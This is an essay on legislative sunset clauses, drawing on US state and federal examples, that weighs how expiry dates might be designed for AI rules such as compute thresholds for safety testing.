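California's yearly review of its AI definitions changes nothing unless the legislature acts on it. Under a sunset clause, inaction does change the law, because the rule ends on a set date unless legislators renew it. People who oppose updating an ordinary law get their way if no bill passes, but when a law has a sunset clause, its supporters have to win another vote to keep it.

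Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in whether they lapse or continue by default when the legislature does nothing, since it can extend a temporary law and repeal a permanent one. The default matters because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one.

The idea behind sunset clauses is at least as old as the US Constitution, which bars Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would force members to reconsider the army regularly and vote on it in front of their constituents. The same reasoning suggests that expiry dates could counter policy drift. If a compute threshold expires after two years, legislators have to reconsider it, and by then they know more about the models. A company that profits from an outdated threshold can no longer keep it by blocking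 amendments.

However, a sunset clause also gives a company that would prefer no rule at all a new way to get rid of one, because it only has to block the renewal. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who objected that sunset clauses give the advantage of inertia to opponents of regulation. Even a popular rule faces this risk at every renewal, so the risk adds up, as it does with frequent reviews.

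### What American states learned

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976 and Texas followed in 1977. By 1982, 36 states had one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Sunset Commission* (2011). These laws mostly put expiry dates on agencies and licensing boards, with a review before each date. Reformers hoped to get rid of agencies and boards that nobody needed.

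The states closed many agencies and boards at first, but then slowed. Daniels reports in *Termination, Innovation and the American States* that they had closed 271 by 1982 and only 54 more by January 1989, for a total of 325. Florida ended 90 agencies but created 104 new ones.

By 1990, 12 of the 36 states with sunset laws had stopped using them. In a survey, Richard Kearney attributed this to the cost of the reviews, intensive lobbying, and disappointment that so few agencies closed. Most of these states had weak legislatures, with part-time members and little professional staff. Alabama's legislature took on so many reviews that it could not do them seriously. South Carolina ended its program in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than they brought in, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006).

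More recent figures also show that most agencies survive. In *Sunset Legislation in the States*, Baugus and Bose (2015) counted 505 reviews in 11 states. Legislators then eliminated 104 boards or laws (21%). Ohio accounts for 79 of these because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. In the other ten states, the share was 11%.

For a rule that has drifted, reform matters more than termination. Baugus and Bose also looked at an unscientific sample of 15 cases, of which seven ended in renewal with significant changes or recommendations, five in renewal without them, and two in abolition. Legislators deferred the last. In Texas, a commission of legislators and members of the public reviews agencies before they expire. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977, which led the state to abolish 42 agencies and programs and to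 merge or transfer another 54. It also reports that 80% of the commission's recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law. The commission is reporting on itself, but its record is still much better than that of the federal reviews of rules affecting small businesses, which usually changed nothing.

One of those reviews, in 2018–19, covered Texas's outdated alcohol laws, which had changed little since 1935. Afterward, the state cut the number of license and permit types from 75 to 36 and replaced separate systems for beer and ale with one. But Texas reviews its agencies roughly every 12 years, so earlier reviews had presumably left most of those laws alone. An expiry date makes legislators review an agency, but they can still renew it without changing its rules.

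### When everyone wants the rule and it still nearly lapses

In 2017 the Texas legislature had to renew five agencies, including the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors. Both chambers agreed the agencies should continue, according to the Texas Tribune (2017). But conservative House members blocked the renewal bill until it missed a deadline. The president of the Senate, Dan Patrick, then held back renewal to pressure the House into passing limits on local taxes and a law on who could use which bathroom, as Community Impact (2017) reported. The session ended without a renewal.

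The Texas law governing medical practice would have expired on September 1, 2017, if legislators had not renewed it, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Medical Board Renewed; Special Session Ends*. The Texas Tribune quoted a warning that "anybody, anywhere could call themselves a doctor". The governor had to call a special session, where the House approved the renewals unanimously on August 11 (Associated Press, 2017).

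So a law that nobody in the House voted against came within three weeks of lapsing, because its importance made it useful for bargaining over something else. The same could happen to an AI safety law, because a legislator can demand more for renewing a law if its expiry would do more harm.

When a law expires, it can also leave a gap in regulation. Florida let its trucking law expire on July 1, 1980, and dealt with safety regulation later in separate bills.

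### Surveillance powers and assault weapons

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress gave the government new surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act and set many of them to expire at the end of 2005. After an intense debate and a short extension, it renewed most of them in March 2006. The renewal added privacy protections, as the blog post *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking* notes. At another deadline, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The reason for this reform was Edward Snowden's disclosure of the program two years earlier, and the expiry date gave Congress an occasion to act.

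Three of the powers lapsed in March 2020. The House and the Senate each passed a bill to renew them but never agreed on a single text. Critics of surveillance won through this deadlock, without persuading a majority.

Another power, Section 702, lets the government collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. Congress created it in 2008 and extended it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) argues that these renewals show the benefits of forcing Congress to deliberate. In 2024 a House proposal to require a warrant to search the messages for Americans' communications failed in a 212–212 tie. The final law put new limits on FBI searches but also required more kinds of companies to help with collection. The deadline therefore produced a serious debate, which both sides used to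 change the law.

Sunset clauses can end protections as well as government powers such as surveillance. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 was set to expire after ten years, a limit that had helped its sponsors win votes. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52–47 to add an extension to another gun bill, but then rejected the bill. President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension. The ban expired that September, although its opponents could not have passed a repeal in the same Senate.

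The 1994 federal assault weapons ban had lost some of its force before it expired, because it defined many of the banned guns by a list of features and manufacturers sold similar guns without those features. Congress could have used the deadline to write a better definition, but it let the ban expire. Still, the ban might not have passed without an expiry date, in which case the alternative was no ban at all. Supporters of an AI safety law may also have to choose between a law that expires and no law.

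### The argument between Gersen and Kysar

Gersen thinks temporary laws suit newly recognized risks especially well. Legislators know little about such a risk at first, and a frightened public may demand too much. A temporary law lets them act at once and decide again later, when they have better evidence and people are calmer. It may also make lobbyists more honest, because they will need legislators' trust at the next renewal. That honesty would be valuable in AI, where companies know much more about their models than legislators do.

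Kysar recommends a presumption against sunset clauses. Legislators can amend an ordinary law when they learn more. In 2008, for example, Congress lifted a ban on HIV-positive visitors that it had enacted in 1993. But that correction took 15 years, and a compute threshold would probably need updating much sooner.

Kysar's point about lobbying has better support. Congress has kept many tax breaks temporary for decades, which gives companies a reason to keep paying lobbyists and donating to campaigns. When a staff member asked one legislator why Congress did not make these tax breaks permanent, the legislator replied, "I'd lose all my friends!" Kysar expects repeated meetings to bring legislators closer to lobbyists, whether or not the lobbyists become more honest.

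Companies may also put off expensive changes required by a temporary rule if they expect the rule to lapse. For example, an AI developer might refuse to build a more secure data center if construction would take three years and the security rule expires in two.

Kysar disagrees with Fagan and Faure less about sunset clauses for new risks than about sunset clauses for laws in general. Kysar's presumption against such clauses is weaker for emergencies and experiments. Fagan and Faure (2011) reply in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation* that the case against sunset clauses is compelling for taxes but that Kysar applies it too broadly.

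Whether a sunset clause helps with policy drift depends largely on whether the outdated law is too strict or too weak. Gersen worries mainly about laws that are too strict because people overreacted, and letting these expire at least moves policy in the right direction. An outdated compute threshold is usually too weak for the danger it was meant to address, so letting it expire removes the remaining protection. Kysar adds that people often underreact to risks, citing the decades of delay in regulating lead, asbestos and cigarettes.

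Sofia Ranchordás (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, defends temporary rules against the complaint that they make the law uncertain. Keeping the law in line with society makes it more dependable in the long run, and may require some uncertainty now. Ranchordás wants regulators to experiment in favor of innovation when they are unsure which rules are best, but makes an exception for uncertainty about risks to public health or safety. Most of the AI rules discussed here fall under that exception.

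Ranchordás also proposes "sunrise" clauses, which delay a rule until regulators know more. *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy* suggests waiting, in some cases, until a technology such as driverless cars is widely on sale. That would be too late for a model that can do serious damage before release. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed such a delay for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, which would start to apply once supporting standards were ready, but no later than fixed dates in 2027 and 2028. Without those dates, anyone able to delay the standards could have delayed the rules indefinitely.

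### AI laws with expiry dates

An expiry date helps whoever benefits when the measure ends, so it can favor either side.

| Measure | What expires | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Federal moratorium proposed in 2025 | A ban on enforcing state AI laws, after ten years | States can regulate again |
| SANDBOX Act, proposed in 2025 | A company's exemption from a federal rule, after two years | The rule applies to the company again |
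| Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act | Duties to tell people they are dealing with AI, in July 2027 | The duties end |
| California toy bill, proposed in 2026 | A ban on toys with companion chatbots, after four years | Companies can sell the toys |

The US House of Representatives passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, after an attempt to shorten it to five years failed. On paper, the expiry date favored the states, but only after ten years. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls about 59,000-fold in that time. Gersen expects people to treat a temporary law as permanent while its expiry is far away, and companies would have had good reason to do so here.

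Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules for two years at a time, up to a total of ten. This is a safer use of expiry because the protective rule applies again by default when an exemption expires. A company must reapply to keep its exemption, which gives officials a chance to check what happened during the previous two years.

The expiry date in Utah's AI law led to a revision that reduced the law's reach. The law took effect in May 2024 and was due to expire a year later. In 2025 the legislature extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the duty to disclose AI use, so that most businesses must do so only when a customer clearly asks.

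The toy bill was meant to give regulators time to write safety standards. But once a fixed four-year ban ended, companies could sell the toys even if the standards did not exist, so they would benefit from delays in writing them. A ban that ended only when the standards took effect would give companies a reason to help finish them.

### Three ways to make a compute threshold expire

Suppose a state requires safety tests for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Two years later, better methods have made the threshold outdated, and 20 models have a dangerous ability. Eight of them used more than 10^26 operations, ten used between 10^25 and 10^26, and two small distilled models used between 10^24 and 10^25. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover 18 of the 20 at a reasonable cost.

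The table shows how many of the dangerous models the law would cover after the two-year deadline. The active legislature updates the number, and the deadlocked one passes nothing.

| Design | Active legislature | Deadlocked legislature |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry | 18 | 8 |
| The whole law expires | 18 | 0 |
| The number expires and a regulator must replace it | 18 | 18 if the regulator acts, 0 if it does not |
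| The number expires and a limit of 10^24 applies until someone replaces it | 18 | 20, plus 150 harmless models |

With an active legislature, all the designs give the same result, so an expiry date is useful only if it makes action more likely. Let u be the chance that legislators would update a permanent law, a the chance that they would update an expiring one, and l the chance that they would let it lapse. Otherwise they renew the old number. An update covers ten more dangerous models and a lapse loses eight, so making the whole law expire helps on average only if

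10 × (a − u) > 8 × l

If the deadline raises the chance of an update from 20% to 50%, the left side is 3. The right side is 2.4 if the chance of a lapse is 30%, which makes the sunset clause slightly better, but 3.2 if the chance is 40%, which makes the permanent law better. If the old threshold covered only two of the dangerous models, a lapse would lose much less protection and an update would add more, so a sunset clause is a better choice for a rule that has already lost most of its force.

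When only the numerical threshold expires, the rest of the law, such as its duty to report incidents, stays in force wherever it does not depend on the threshold. Legislative deadlock also matters less because the regulator can set a new threshold alone. But the regulator may be short of staff or delayed by lawsuits, and a deadlocked legislature cannot correct a bad choice. The drafters also have to specify what happens if the regulator misses the deadline for setting a new threshold. If the law covers models "above the current threshold" and there is none, a court could decide that it covers nothing.

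The stricter default protects people best during a deadlock and, like the deadline for hazardous waste, gives industry a reason to want a decision. Kysar acknowledges that a sunset clause can work as a "penalty default", a result unpleasant enough to make legislators act, but considers it too blunt for laws in general. A sunset clause for an outdated threshold would apply much more narrowly.

The drawback is that 150 harmless models, some of them from universities and start-ups, need tests. A small group that likes the strict limit could also block a sensible replacement, just as opponents of a rule can block its renewal. And legislators may keep postponing a default they find too painful. A 1997 law created a formula that automatically cut Medicare's payments to doctors when spending grew too fast. From 2003 onward, Congress passed 17 temporary measures to stop the cuts, and in 2015 it repealed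 the formula.

A default that companies can tolerate is therefore more likely to last than one that is as severe as possible. The state could set the default at 5 × 10^24, for example, and exempt developers with little revenue from the most expensive tests. The state could also combine the last two designs by letting the regulator replace the default, so that a deadlocked legislature would not leave harmless models under the strict limit for years. Any replacement would need its own expiry date, since better training methods will eventually make the new number outdated too.
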